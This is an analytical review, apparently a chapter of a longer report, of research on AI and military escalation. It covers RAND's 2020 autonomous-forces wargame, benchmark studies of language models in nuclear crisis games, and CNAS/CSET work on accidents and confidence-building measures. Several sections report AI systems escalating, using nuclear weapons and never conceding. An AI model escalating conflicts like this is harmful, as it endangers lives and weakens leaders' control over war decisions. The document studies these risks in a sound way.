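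There is still very little evidence of how AI affects strategic stability, and Horowitz wrote in 2026 that nuclear forces were too early in adopting it for anyone to measure the effect. Researchers could eventually test his prediction by checking whether the countries least sure of their second-strike forces automate first and take the most risks. But governments keep the details of their nuclear command systems secret, so the first clear evidence may come from an accident.

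## The 2020 RAND wargame with autonomous forces

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues, reports the results of a wargame about a non-nuclear conflict in which every country's forces included machines that could act by themselves. RAND described the report as exploratory. In an interview, RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said the question behind the game was whether a conflict can also escalate at machine speed if machines make decisions at machine speed.

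The game was set in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four had AI and autonomous systems, including automated missile defenses, uncrewed aircraft and, on the Chinese side, a fictional program called Laoshi that helped commanders make decisions.

### From a one-ship blockade to a missile attack

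Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation published an account of the game's moves in December 2020. China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut off a Chinese aircraft carrier from Laoshi, but this had little effect because the carrier was so old-fashioned. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They made their ships' missile defenses fully autonomous, while China only watched the exercise.

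Next, China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American side could not see the point of the move, and the blockade failed. China then escalated to unrestricted submarine operations, using AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian vessels in port. An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft.

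No one had died until Japan and the United States, deciding that China had gone too far, sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the two countries' fleets near the Senkakus. Some missiles got through the defenses, and the fleets retreated out of range with some damage and casualties. China declared victory and the game ended there, though the American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

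Wong's team had speculated before the game that robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. That was roughly what happened at first, but Wong said "It was a different game" once the first people died.

RAND calls what happened inadvertent escalation, meaning that the two sides intensified the conflict through actions they did not intend or expect to have that effect. China may have thought it low-risk to attack uncrewed ships and aircraft, but its opponents treated the attacks as a reason to sink a submarine.

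According to RAND's summary, the speed of autonomous systems caused inadvertent escalation in the game. The moves are rather weak evidence for this. A blockade and a submarine campaign leave people time to think, and the Japanese and American side, which relied mostly on human decisions, was the first to choose to kill people. Speed may have mattered more once missiles were flying, but by then both sides had decided to fight. The sequence of events better fits the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's explanation, which puts more emphasis on how hard it was to interpret the AI's moves and how easy it seemed to attack an uncrewed target.

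### Crewed ships and autonomy settings as signals

RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) describes an older idea that helps explain why. Troops stationed abroad can act like a plate-glass window, which an attacker has to smash before reaching anything else. The United States sent an Army brigade to West Berlin in 1961 partly so that a Soviet invasion would have to go through American soldiers. An attacker risks less by destroying an uncrewed ship in the same position, because the ship's owner can lose it without having to explain any deaths.

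The game also suggested that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker commitment. This and the first finding could both be true, though they seem to contradict each other. An ally may be satisfied that the ships are still there, while a rival wonders what would happen if it sank one. RAND offers both findings only as possibilities.

Robots may also make war more attractive to the side that owns them. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, used a mathematical model of two major powers confronting each other over a third country. It found that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the chance of success, lowering the economic cost or increasing the political benefits of fighting. But robots had no significant effect on Russian public support for an intervention in an imagined scenario. Leaders, who make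 the decision, may think differently from the public.

The players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve. A commander who switches a weapon to autonomous mode gives up the chance to hesitate later. Sacks gives the example of a blockade by autonomous vessels that will attack anything that comes within a set distance. If the vessels work reliably and the approaching force knows it, both sides know what distance will trigger an attack, and he considers this the most stable arrangement. If the vessels are unreliable but the other side believes they work, the defender is bluffing successfully. The situation is dangerous when the vessels work but the attacker doesn't believe it, because the attacker may sail into the blockade.

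Nobody can see from outside which mode a ship's computer is in, so a government could announce that its weapons were autonomous and quietly leave people in charge. The effect of such signals is also hard to judge. In the game, China did nothing in response to the autonomous missile defenses near the Senkakus, which could mean that the signal deterred it, that it didn't believe the signal, or that it had never planned to attack the exercise.

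Machines may also be bad at reading signals, especially attempts to calm things down. In *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird, one of Wong's co-authors, gives the example of one side slowing its attacks to make room for negotiations. A program built to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat the pause as a good moment to attack. Laird also worries that if NATO used swarms of fast autonomous weapons against air defenses in Kaliningrad to help expel an invading army from the Baltics, Russian leaders might think NATO was preparing to attack their nuclear forces. Those forces depend on some of the same radars and command posts as the air defenses.

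### Who decides and who is at risk

RAND's framework classifies each side by whether people or machines make most of the decisions and whether most of its forces on the battlefield are crewed or uncrewed, which gives four combinations. RAND considered escalation less likely, and mistakes less damaging, when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting. It considered the reverse, in which machines make the decisions and people are exposed to harm, more dangerous.

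The game's Japanese and American forces were close to the safer combination, and China was close to the dangerous one. China's case shows how the danger is supposed to work:

1. A machine chooses a move, such as sending one destroyer to one port, for reasons that its opponents can't work out.
2. They have to guess what the move means, and any human commander who could explain it or call it off may not understand it either.
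3. They eventually respond with force. Because China has been slow to replace its crewed vessels, the response kills Chinese sailors.
4. The deaths create pressure to retaliate that the loss of a drone would not have created.

If the submarine had been uncrewed, the fourth step might not have happened. The Americans might have understood the blockade if a Chinese admiral had chosen it, though human leaders also make baffling moves.

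The framework is less useful as advice to one country, because the outcome depends on both sides. Japan and the United States used uncrewed aircraft to hunt submarines, which by RAND's reasoning should have made the situation safer, but it may also have made China more willing to shoot. The aircraft then became part of the reason for killing a submarine crew. The supposedly safer arrangement also put Japan and the United States at a military disadvantage. They were left reacting to China, which largely decided when the conflict would escalate, so a government that cares about winning might copy China.

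### What one game can show

RAND's *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016) says people in the Pentagon use the word "wargame" for many things, including group discussions and training exercises. Its author expects a wargame to have at least two opposing sides, as Wong's game did. That makes the game more informative than a panel of experts in one way, because players have to deal with opponents who don't do what they expect.

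The RAND game was a weak experiment. Its scenario, in which China dominates the region and announces that it will impose its will, was already close to conflict. CNA's *Wargame Pathologies* (2019), written after long discussions with the Naval War College, treats every part of a game as a possible source of error, including the scenario, rules, players and analysis.

Laoshi was an imaginary AI system, so people had to decide how it behaved, either through rules written in advance or by judgment during the game. Wong said that the machines "escalated in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage". This shows that people could imagine machines behaving that way and that other people found the behavior hard to handle, but it isn't evidence of how a real military AI would behave. Sacks writes that recent wargames have "demonstrated" that autonomous systems are worse than people at understanding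 signals. A game with imaginary machines can't demonstrate that, and RAND said only that it was likely.

The wargame also had no control group. To find out whether autonomy caused the escalation, RAND would have needed to run the same crisis with similar players, but with crewed ships and human decisions. That game might also have ended in a missile attack.

Even with a control group, a few games would not be enough to show whether autonomy makes escalation more likely. If a single game is run and it escalates, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate of escalation runs from about 2.5 percent to 100 percent. Researchers might instead run ten games with autonomous forces and ten without, and find that eight of the first group escalate but only four of the second. A difference at least that large would occur about one time in six even if autonomy had no effect.

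*Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran in early 2023 as a randomized controlled trial. The players had at least ten years of experience in national security, and what they knew about a rival's use of AI varied by group. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial board game to see how remotely operated and autonomous vehicles would perform in small battles. Combat performance is easier to simulate in a game than escalation because designers can assign each vehicle odds of hitting its target, but nobody knows the odds that a president will retaliate. PolicyEd, an educational site, says good analytic games need believable play, players who resemble the real decision-makers, and enough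 repetitions to rule out a fluke.

A single game can still show that something is possible. Wong cites the RAND strategist Thomas Schelling, who remarked that nobody, however intelligent, can list the things that have not occurred to them. The players found a route from an attack on an empty cargo ship to a missile attack on two navies, and none of the steps is absurd. Before the game, it was easy to assume that a fight between robots would stay between robots. Analysts can now examine each step separately. For example, they could ask hundreds of officials whether they would kill a submarine crew in retaliation for the loss of a drone, without running another game. RAND recommended playing more scenarios and evaluating whether new weapons and new ways of using them would cause escalation. One game is enough to justify those recommendations, but it would be a poor reason to cancel a weapon.

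### Language models in the players' seats

Researchers can now ask a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, what it would do in a crisis game. In a CSIS exercise called *Red Kraken*, a program trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the role of Beijing against members of Congress.

In the influential early study *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and a few games ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues shared Geist and Lohn's worry that officials would trust a program's advice too much. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United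 States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

Tests of newer models have not settled the matter. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three of them play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intended action and, at the same time, secretly chose their actual one. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level of escalation.

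| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike, or went further | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, though it looks like the model most likely to start one. Payne's rules included a small chance that an accident would replace a player's choice with something more aggressive, and accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. In one of them, however, it had already chosen a large nuclear campaign. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, in one game. Anyone who read only the last column would mistake the effect of the accident rule for a model's preference, which is the same problem that Laoshi raises.

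Deadlines seemed to make a great difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its opponents had often predicted from its earlier restraint that it would back down. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect can't be completely separated from that of the scenarios. None of the models ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. That is worrying, but somebody had to win these games, and a model may have treated a concession as a loss.

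Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used single multiple-choice questions rather than long games. The questions were based on 151 scenarios, about half of them crises that might escalate. They asked eight models every version of every question five times and collected 380,560 responses. In the crises, the share of responses recommending the threat or use of nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent (ERNIE 4.5) to 23 percent (GLM-4.7). Nearly all of these were threats. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2 percent of each model's answers, and none of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

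GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Part of the gap between them arises because a game gives a model many chances to use a nuclear weapon, while a question gives it one. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had an independent 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, the chance that it would do so at least once would be about 28 percent. GPT-5.2 did so in 64 percent of its games, so the number of turns can't explain the whole gap. An opponent who keeps escalating, a deadline and the prospect of losing probably account for much of the rest. A model doesn't seem to have a single rate of escalation that researchers can measure and apply to a real crisis.

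Models are also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues put the same crisis question to a model five times, changing only the order of the options, it gave the same answer every time in 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea, compared with 10 percent when advising the United States. This could reflect real differences in policy, since some countries do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. But if a model plays the enemy in an exercise, officials could come away with an exaggerated idea of that enemy's aggression and have no easy way to tell.

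Several other limitations make these numbers unreliable as forecasts. Neither study tested people on the same scenarios, so neither can show whether a model is more dangerous than a president. The multiple-choice format leaves out things leaders do in real crises, such as consulting allies, sending private messages or asking for more information. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 responses about escalation. The results also apply only to particular versions of the models, which a government would presumably combine with its own instructions and secret documents. Seven of the nine nuclear powers have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so someone would still have to decide to follow a model's advice.

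These studies provide evidence that Wong's game couldn't, because a real program chose the moves. They support the claim that machines can behave in ways their opponents misread, since Payne's models repeatedly and wrongly treated restraint as weakness. They provide little evidence about speed, RAND's original question, because language models that take turns in a game don't compete on speed.

Less escalation is not always safer. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), one American team played a Taiwan crisis with AI making its decisions and another played it with people deciding. The AI team was more cautious. The human team sent escorts through a Chinese blockade and told China that it regarded an attack on an American satellite as an act of war. China backed down in the human team's game but invaded Taiwan in the AI team's. Each version was played only once,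 so the difference could easily be luck, but a researcher who scored only aggression would have given the AI team the better mark even though its game ended in war.

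## CNAS on accidents as a danger rivals share, 2018–2022

Scharre and Lewis mostly advised the American military about its own machines. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, argued that such advice could never be enough, because other countries soon copy any important military technology and their accidents can hurt Americans too. Over the next four years, researchers at CNAS and CSET studied what rivals could do together about such accidents.

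### Danzig on superiority and security

Danzig, whose report Open Philanthropy funded, accepts that the United States has good reasons to want better technology than its rivals, above all to deter attacks. But he writes that "superiority is not synonymous with security". Deterrence can't prevent accidents, because it only influences people who are deciding whether to attack. American advances also tend to spread quickly to countries that may care less about safety or have less money for it. Danzig therefore expects progress toward superiority to increase the risk of losing control.

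He expects technologies that are complex, opaque, new and interactive to bring accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects", which arise when systems affect one another in ways nobody planned. He applies the argument to synthetic biology as well as AI and autonomous systems, and thinks it holds for any dangerous new technology. A germ or computer virus that escapes abroad could do as much harm in America as one that escapes at home.

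Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States has a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that would harm everyone, and four other countries each have a 3 percent chance. The chance of at least one such accident in a year is about 12.4 percent. Making the US program perfectly safe would reduce that only to 11.5 percent, while halving the risk in each of the other four countries would reduce it to 6.8 percent. This reasoning is strongest for germs and computer viruses, which spread by themselves. An autonomous weapon that attacks its owner's trucks mainly harms its owner, unless it also fires across a border or somebody mistakes the accident for an attack.

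Danzig draws his lessons from nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), he said nuclear weapons had been comparatively easy to control because they can't think, copy themselves or rewrite their own code. He uses insecure computer networks as an example of acting too late, since making a technology safe is extremely expensive, and may be impossible, once everyone depends on it.

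He also points to the start of the First World War. Railroads and telegraphs let the great powers mobilize huge armies quickly, which put pressure on each to move first. When the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without also attacking France, his generals told him that changing the plan would throw the army into chaos. The episode is a good example of a system too complicated for its owners to change in a hurry, but a weaker example of an accident, because historians still disagree about how much German leaders wanted a war.

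Danzig thinks keeping a human in the loop is of "little and declining benefit", which puts him at odds with Scharre's 2016 study for the same institute. One reason is that people in a modern battle see little of it themselves. A missile crew looks at a screen on which a computer has combined the sensor readings and chosen what to display. If the computer is wrong, the crew has nothing else to check it against. In an example from Breaking Defense, software wrongly attributes a North Korean cyberattack to Russia, so the human who decides whether to retaliate is considering the wrong country. Danzig adds that the military can't test its systems against everything an enemy will do, whereas companies can try out self-driving cars on public roads.

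The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fits Danzig's account well, but Petrov doesn't, because his information also came from a computer and he still saw that it made little sense. Danzig's argument is mostly about whether people can prevent the first mistake, while Scharre mainly claimed that they can stop it from happening again.

Danzig wants the military to shift some of its effort from preparing for enemies to preparing for accidents. He says designers should plan from the start for how a system will fail and recover. One model is Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear program. Its makers set it to shut down after a certain time. He also wants outside "red teams" to look for errors the designers missed.

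Danzig's report also reproduces six questions that Jason Matheny, later CSET's first director, used before starting research programs for the intelligence agencies. The questions include how long a major rival would need to turn the technology into a weapon, whether the United States would regret developing it if somebody stole it, and how foreign intelligence services might misinterpret the program.

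Danzig thinks the hardest part is working with opponents on accident reporting, shared controls, common emergency plans, norms and treaties. He cites nuclear arms control, which was slow and imperfect but, in his view, made the world safer. Many experts in the 1960s expected dozens of nuclear powers, and today there are nine. But he says nobody can reliably estimate the risks of new technology, so he cannot say how much superiority a country should give up for more safety.

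### How AI could start a war nobody wanted

CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Horowitz and Scharre, followed workshops in 2019 and 2020 and is more specific about AI. Several of the dangers it describes can arise without any system malfunctioning.

The most general danger is speed. Chinese writers have imagined a battlefield "singularity", and Americans a "hyperwar", in which fighting becomes too fast for people to follow, and this could happen even if no country wanted it. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its rivals used "Terminators" that made faster decisions, even if those decisions were bad. When fighting moves that fast, a minor mistake could grow into a large battle before any leader heard about it, and leaders might struggle to stop the fighting.

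Machines could also cause trouble in disputed areas before a war begins. A ship's captain can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but a drone needs that order turned into specific instructions in advance, and nobody can foresee every encounter. The drone might follow its instructions perfectly and still do something no sensible captain would do. The other side would then have to guess whether a person had ordered it, as the American side had to guess what the one-ship blockade meant in RAND's wargame.

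If a drone is out of radio contact, its owner can't call it back after a ceasefire. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to the Battle of New Orleans, which American and British troops fought after a peace treaty because the news traveled slowly. Software that warns of an attack could mislead people who trust it too much. Leaders may also misjudge who would win a war, because it is harder to compare two countries' software than to count their tanks, though AI might help them judge this better if it improved intelligence. They may also take more risks if they expect fewer of their own people to die.

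Horowitz and Scharre admit that many of these problems are old. Human forces also lose contact with headquarters, misread orders and leave the enemy unsure of their intentions. Brittle machines would plausibly make this worse, but Horowitz and Scharre can't say by how much. Drones don't get frightened or angry, and a navy that programmed its drones to retreat when a situation was unclear might have fewer incidents than one that relied on nervous captains.

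### Would rivalry lead to untested weapons?

Horowitz and Scharre also worry that competition will push militaries to use AI before they have tested it properly. Each country would prefer to finish its tests. But if it suspects a rival is skipping some, it may skip some too to avoid falling behind, which gives the rival a reason to skip more. Both could end up with less reliable weapons and no advantage. Scharre had argued in Foreign Affairs (2019) that the belief in a race was a greater danger to each country than falling behind.

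Scharre (2021) nevertheless objects to calling this an "AI arms race". *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more rivals. Normal growth is 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 percent and can reach 25. By one outside estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or about 0.7 percent of its budget. Doubling that amount the next year would have increased its total budget by only about 0.7 percent.

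Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", meaning that the steps one country takes to protect itself make others less secure, and their responses may leave everyone worse off. Germany's interest in poison gas during the First World War, for example, came partly from fear of French work on it. Soldiers on both sides suffered, and neither side gained much.

Wallace's test works well for battleships but is of little use for software, which is so cheap that two countries could race frantically without much effect on their budgets. Scharre's worry about testing would be just as serious in a cheap race. His objection to the phrase makes more sense as practical advice, since officials who think they are in a race may be more willing to cut corners.

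His most detailed evidence that militaries cut corners comes from the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft whose rotors tilt so it can take off like a helicopter. Four crashes during its development killed 30 American service members. Government investigators found that schedule pressure had led the program to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused an April 2000 crash that killed 19 people. The program's manager said that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than doing all the testing they could.

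The Osprey case shows that the military will skip tests under pressure, but that pressure came from a budget deadline, not a foreign rival. Scharre has less evidence that rivalry has this effect. He and Horowitz mention the hurried introduction of poison gas, and they suggest that competition between companies contributed to accidents with self-driving cars and airliner autopilots. But companies can lose customers to a competitor within months, whereas a peacetime military may not find out for decades whether it is ahead.

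Will Roper, then the U.S. Air Force's chief weapons buyer, put the opposing view in 2020: "The only thing worse than fearing AI itself is fearing not having it." Losing a war because of outdated weapons would be worse than most accidents, and armed forces often adopt new technology later than private companies. Armed forces also accept accidents as part of their work. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents outside war between 2006 and 2020. Horowitz and Scharre agree that moving too slowly is a danger and that taking more risks in wartime may be reasonable.

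Scharre's best reply is that a weapons program can be both slow and hasty. The F-35 went into production before its first test flight, yet it took 25 years from initial idea to first operational deployment. *Machine Failing* (2024) likewise traces military accidents to flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software. If contracts, funding and poor data cause much of the delay, the Pentagon could fix those problems and still finish its tests, which would address much of Roper's complaint. The two sides would still disagree in a war, when a six-month test might lead to deaths.

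A military that doesn't rush might still field unsafe AI, because time alone wouldn't make its tests adequate. Scharre quotes a 2019 RAND assessment that the Pentagon's methods were "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications".

### Measures short of a treaty

Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney had already suggested in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that militaries could manage the risks of AI through confidence-building measures. These measures stop short of an arms treaty but make rivals less likely to misread each other. The best-known example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

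Such measures can make a conflict less deadly even if they fail to prevent it. Indian and Chinese troops fought on their Himalayan border in 2020 despite several agreements meant to keep the peace there, but they mostly avoided using guns, as the agreements required.

Horowitz and Scharre discuss 13 measures as ideas for further study, without specifically endorsing them. Eight involve talking or testing.

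| Measure | What it would do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Public principles for military AI | Commit a government to responsible use, as the Pentagon did in 2020 | Hollow if the government plainly ignores them |
| Talks between academics | Let experts explore ideas without committing their governments | Governments don't have to do anything |
| Talks between militaries | Let officers ask privately about a rival's machines | Hardest to arrange when trust is lowest |
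| A written code of conduct | Set shared rules, probably without legal force | Could be too vague to matter, or expose those who follow it if others cheat |
| Public statements about testing | Show that leaders value it | Officials could use accident risk as an excuse for doing nothing |
| Openness about testing methods | Show how a military tests AI without revealing what its weapons can do | Could help a rival build better weapons |
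| International testing standards | Define what counts as good testing | Nobody could enforce them, and they too could help a rival |
| Joint civilian research on AI safety | Bring scientists together, as the American and Soviet space programs did in 1975 | The results could improve a rival's weapons |

Most of these measures require little of a government, which can praise careful testing and then skip it. Scharre therefore recommends "costly signals", such as paying for safety research and AI testing facilities. A rival can see some of that spending but can't tell how good the tests are.

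Two other measures concern nuclear weapons. One is a promise by governments that a person will make every decision to launch. This would rule out an automatic "Dead Hand" launch system like the one the Soviet Union reportedly considered, and any calming effect such a system might have on leaders in a crisis. Horowitz and Scharre think cheating would do little harm, because most countries would sign only if they already intended to keep people in charge. By the same reasoning, the promise would change little at first, but it might make human control harder to abandon later.

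Governments could also agree not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines or aircraft that are meant to return. As far as Horowitz and Scharre knew in 2021, nobody had any, so it was a good time for a ban. They mention Russia's Status-6 as a possible obstacle, but if it travels one way to its target, it arguably falls under their exception for missiles and torpedoes.

### An Incidents at Sea agreement for machines

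The most developed of the 13 proposals borrows from an agreement between the American and Soviet navies. Smith, in *Incidents‐at‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, writes that the United States proposed talks in 1968 and the Soviets accepted in 1970. Naval staffs then negotiated the agreement in only two nine-day sessions, a speed Smith attributes to practical discussions and a lack of political attention. According to the State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas*, the agreement was signed and took effect on 25 May 1972.

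The agreement restricted dangerous maneuvers and harassment, gave ships ways to communicate about the presence of submarines and the movements of surface vessels, and set up regular consultations. Horowitz and Scharre want something similar for autonomous systems, especially at sea and in the air.

The rules on maneuvers are the best suited to drones, because a passing ship can tell by radar whether a drone came too close but can't inspect its code. The rules would have to be more exact than those for people, because a captain can judge what counts as harassment and a drone probably can't. A minimum distance from crewed ships would suit a drone better than a rule against harassment.

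The consultations carry over as well, since officers would still hold them. They could work better than in 1972 in one respect, because engineers who fix a drone's software can update every drone of that type, whereas disciplining a reckless captain corrects only one person. Until the update, all of those drones might repeat the mistake. Afterward, the other navy has to take the correction on trust until it has watched the drones for a while.

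Communication at sea is harder with autonomous systems, because there may be nobody aboard to answer a question or interpret an odd signal. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that countries could set up a hotline for incidents and share information about plans to send autonomous systems into disputed areas.

They also look back to prize law, which for centuries governed how warships and privateers behaved far from their governments, including which ships they could attack and how they had to treat the crews. It broke down when submarines arrived, because a submarine had to surface to follow it, which exposed the submarine to attack. A rule for drones would probably fail in the same way if obeying it made them easy to destroy.

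A country could also act alone by announcing that its drones will never fire first but will fire back. If every country did this and every drone behaved correctly, no drone would start a fight. But a drone that mistook a flare for gunfire could start one while following its instructions.

Another proposal is to mark autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals. A fighter pilot can tip a wing to show an opponent missiles that are hard to fake, but a light doesn't prove that a system is operating autonomously, especially if the system can switch modes. Even an accurate signal could mislead a foreign captain, who would know less about the system than the military operating it. If Hawley is right about the Hornet shootdown, an American officer misunderstood his own Patriot batteries.

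Countries could also keep autonomous systems out of certain places, such as demilitarized zones, airline routes or disputed waters. Compliance is fairly easy to check, but a government may refuse to keep its drones out of waters it claims, because staying out could look like giving up the claim.

### Helping a rival make safer weapons

Some of these measures could do harm, because helping a rival with safety could make its AI reliable enough to use in weapons it would otherwise have held back. CSET's Imbrie and Kania had already described this problem in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (2019). Like Scharre, they feared that countries would rush to field unreliable AI. They wanted the United States to cooperate selectively with China and Russia to correct misperceptions, share more about policies and capabilities, and guard against inadvertent escalation.

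Whether to help therefore depends on what the rival would do without help. Suppose an unreliable weapon in the rival's hands does the United States 13 units of expected harm, 10 through accidents and 3 through deliberate use. A reliable version does 6 units, 1 through accidents and 5 through deliberate use. These numbers are invented, and *q* is the probability that the rival would field the unreliable version. If the United States refuses to help, its expected harm is 13*q*. If it helps, and the rival then certainly fields the reliable version, the harm is 6. Helping is better when

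$$q > \frac{6}{13} \approx 0.46$$

Imbrie and Kania leave the question of how much each country cares about reliability to later research, so they give no estimate of *q*. The National Security Commission on AI, a panel advising the American government, thought Russia and China were likely to field systems that had been tested less than American ones. If so, *q* may be high and the case for helping is stronger than it looks, but a military that accepts unreliable weapons may not want the help.

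Later researchers have tried to separate safer forms of cooperation from riskier ones. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes that nontechnical talks are less likely to speed up Chinese AI. Possible topics include risk management, "red lines" for dangerous capabilities and how to run a safety institute. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) weighs individual areas of technical research, including verification, against four risks of working with a rival.

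### When arms control succeeds

Confidence-building measures put few limits on what countries can build. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), by Scharre and Megan Lamberth, examines when countries will accept stricter limits. They think that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible because AI has so many civilian uses, but that limits on particular military uses might work.

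Countries have to want the limit, which depends on how useful the weapon is compared with how horrible it seems. ("Horrible" covers threats to stability as well as suffering.) The limit must also be practical, and Scharre and Lamberth give four main conditions for this:

- There is a clear line between what is allowed and what is forbidden.
- Armed forces can obey the rule in a real war.
- Countries can tell whether others are obeying it.
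- Only a few countries have to agree.

Countries' willingness to limit a weapon tends to depend most on how useful it is. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, but countries have been much more willing to give up chemical weapons, which are less valuable to them. The ban on lasers that cause permanent blindness has held partly because it still lets armies use lasers to dazzle people temporarily. Rules on submarines and on bombing cities failed in the world wars, when forces found them too hard to follow. Scharre and Lamberth think armies keep to such rules in wartime mainly because they fear the enemy will respond in kind.

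Scharre and Lamberth derived these conditions from past cases, so it isn't surprising that those cases fit. The conditions are less helpful for predicting which weapons people will find intolerable. Scharre and Lamberth admit that it isn't obvious why being blinded by a laser is worse than being killed. Still, under these conditions, some limits on AI look much more promising than others.

| Possible limit | Military cost of accepting it | Is the line clear? | Can others check? | Who has to agree? |
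|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum distances for autonomous ships | Low | Yes | Yes, by watching | The navies in the area |
| A person decides every nuclear launch | Low for most nuclear powers | Fairly | Hardly | Nine countries |
| No autonomous weapons that target people | Disputed | Less so, since weapons can switch modes | Hardly | Many countries |
| No AI for tracking missile launchers | High | No, since ordinary intelligence uses similar software | Hardly | A few major powers |

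The rule for ships ranks highest, but it would not address Geist and Lohn's fear that a country will think its nuclear forces are vulnerable. The limit that would address that fear most directly ranks lowest.

### Verification and the incentives of China and Russia

Software is difficult to inspect because a government could show inspectors one version of a weapon's code and install another after they left. An article in Lawfare points out that lying is easier when a technology reveals little about its owner's plans. Openness is also risky for honest governments, because the details that would prove a weapon safe might show an enemy how to defeat it. For now, agreements on military AI probably have to cover behavior that others can see, or rely on promises that countries would want to keep anyway.

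Some evidence suggests that China might be interested in confidence-building measures with the United States. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, proposed such measures in February 2020, including on military AI, and cited the Incidents at Sea agreement. The Chinese writers who described a battlefield singularity also recognized that AI could make war too fast for people to control. Both countries have good reason to avoid accidents, since a collision or a mistaken shot at sea could be one of the most likely causes of a war between them, according to *Machine Failing*.

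But the United States and China already had agreements of this kind from 1998 and 2014, and dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft continued. Horowitz and Scharre see the agreements as something to build on, but they may also suggest that another one wouldn't help much. American forces operate near China's coast far more than Chinese forces operate near America's, so Beijing may think that safer encounters mostly benefit the United States. Some captains may also come dangerously close on purpose, to press a territorial claim. Rules against misunderstandings won't stop them, but such rules might work if China decided that the risk of an accident outweighed the value of the pressure.

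Russia's incentives look less favorable. Imbrie and Kania cite reports that it planned to deploy Status-6, since renamed Poseidon, by 2027. If Russia wants such a weapon because it fears American missile defenses, a promise about AI safety gives it little reason to stop. It has a stronger reason to make sure Poseidon obeys orders, but it can do that without an agreement.

Scharre concedes that China and Russia may not cooperate in good faith, and he advises the United States to improve its own testing regardless. That would make American weapons safer, but if Danzig is right, much of the danger would remain, because an accident in another country's navy could still start a war.

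## The 2021 CSET brief on AI accidents

Arnold and Toner imagined an accident of this kind, though in their story the faulty machine belongs to the United States. Many people in 2021 already worried about deliberate misuse of AI, and Arnold and Toner wanted policymakers to worry about accidental failures as well. Only two of their 12 invented scenarios involve weapons, and most are civilian, set in places such as power grids, hospitals and a chip factory.

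"AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat" predicted that AI would cause more accidents than the space shuttle or nuclear power because it would be used almost everywhere. It also predicted that flawed models would stay in use. Airlines and federal agencies still run programs in COBOL, a language from around 1960, so a model built in 2020 could still be running decades later. Chatbot companies have replaced their models much faster, but armed forces keep equipment for a long time, as the US Army did with the Patriot missile system.

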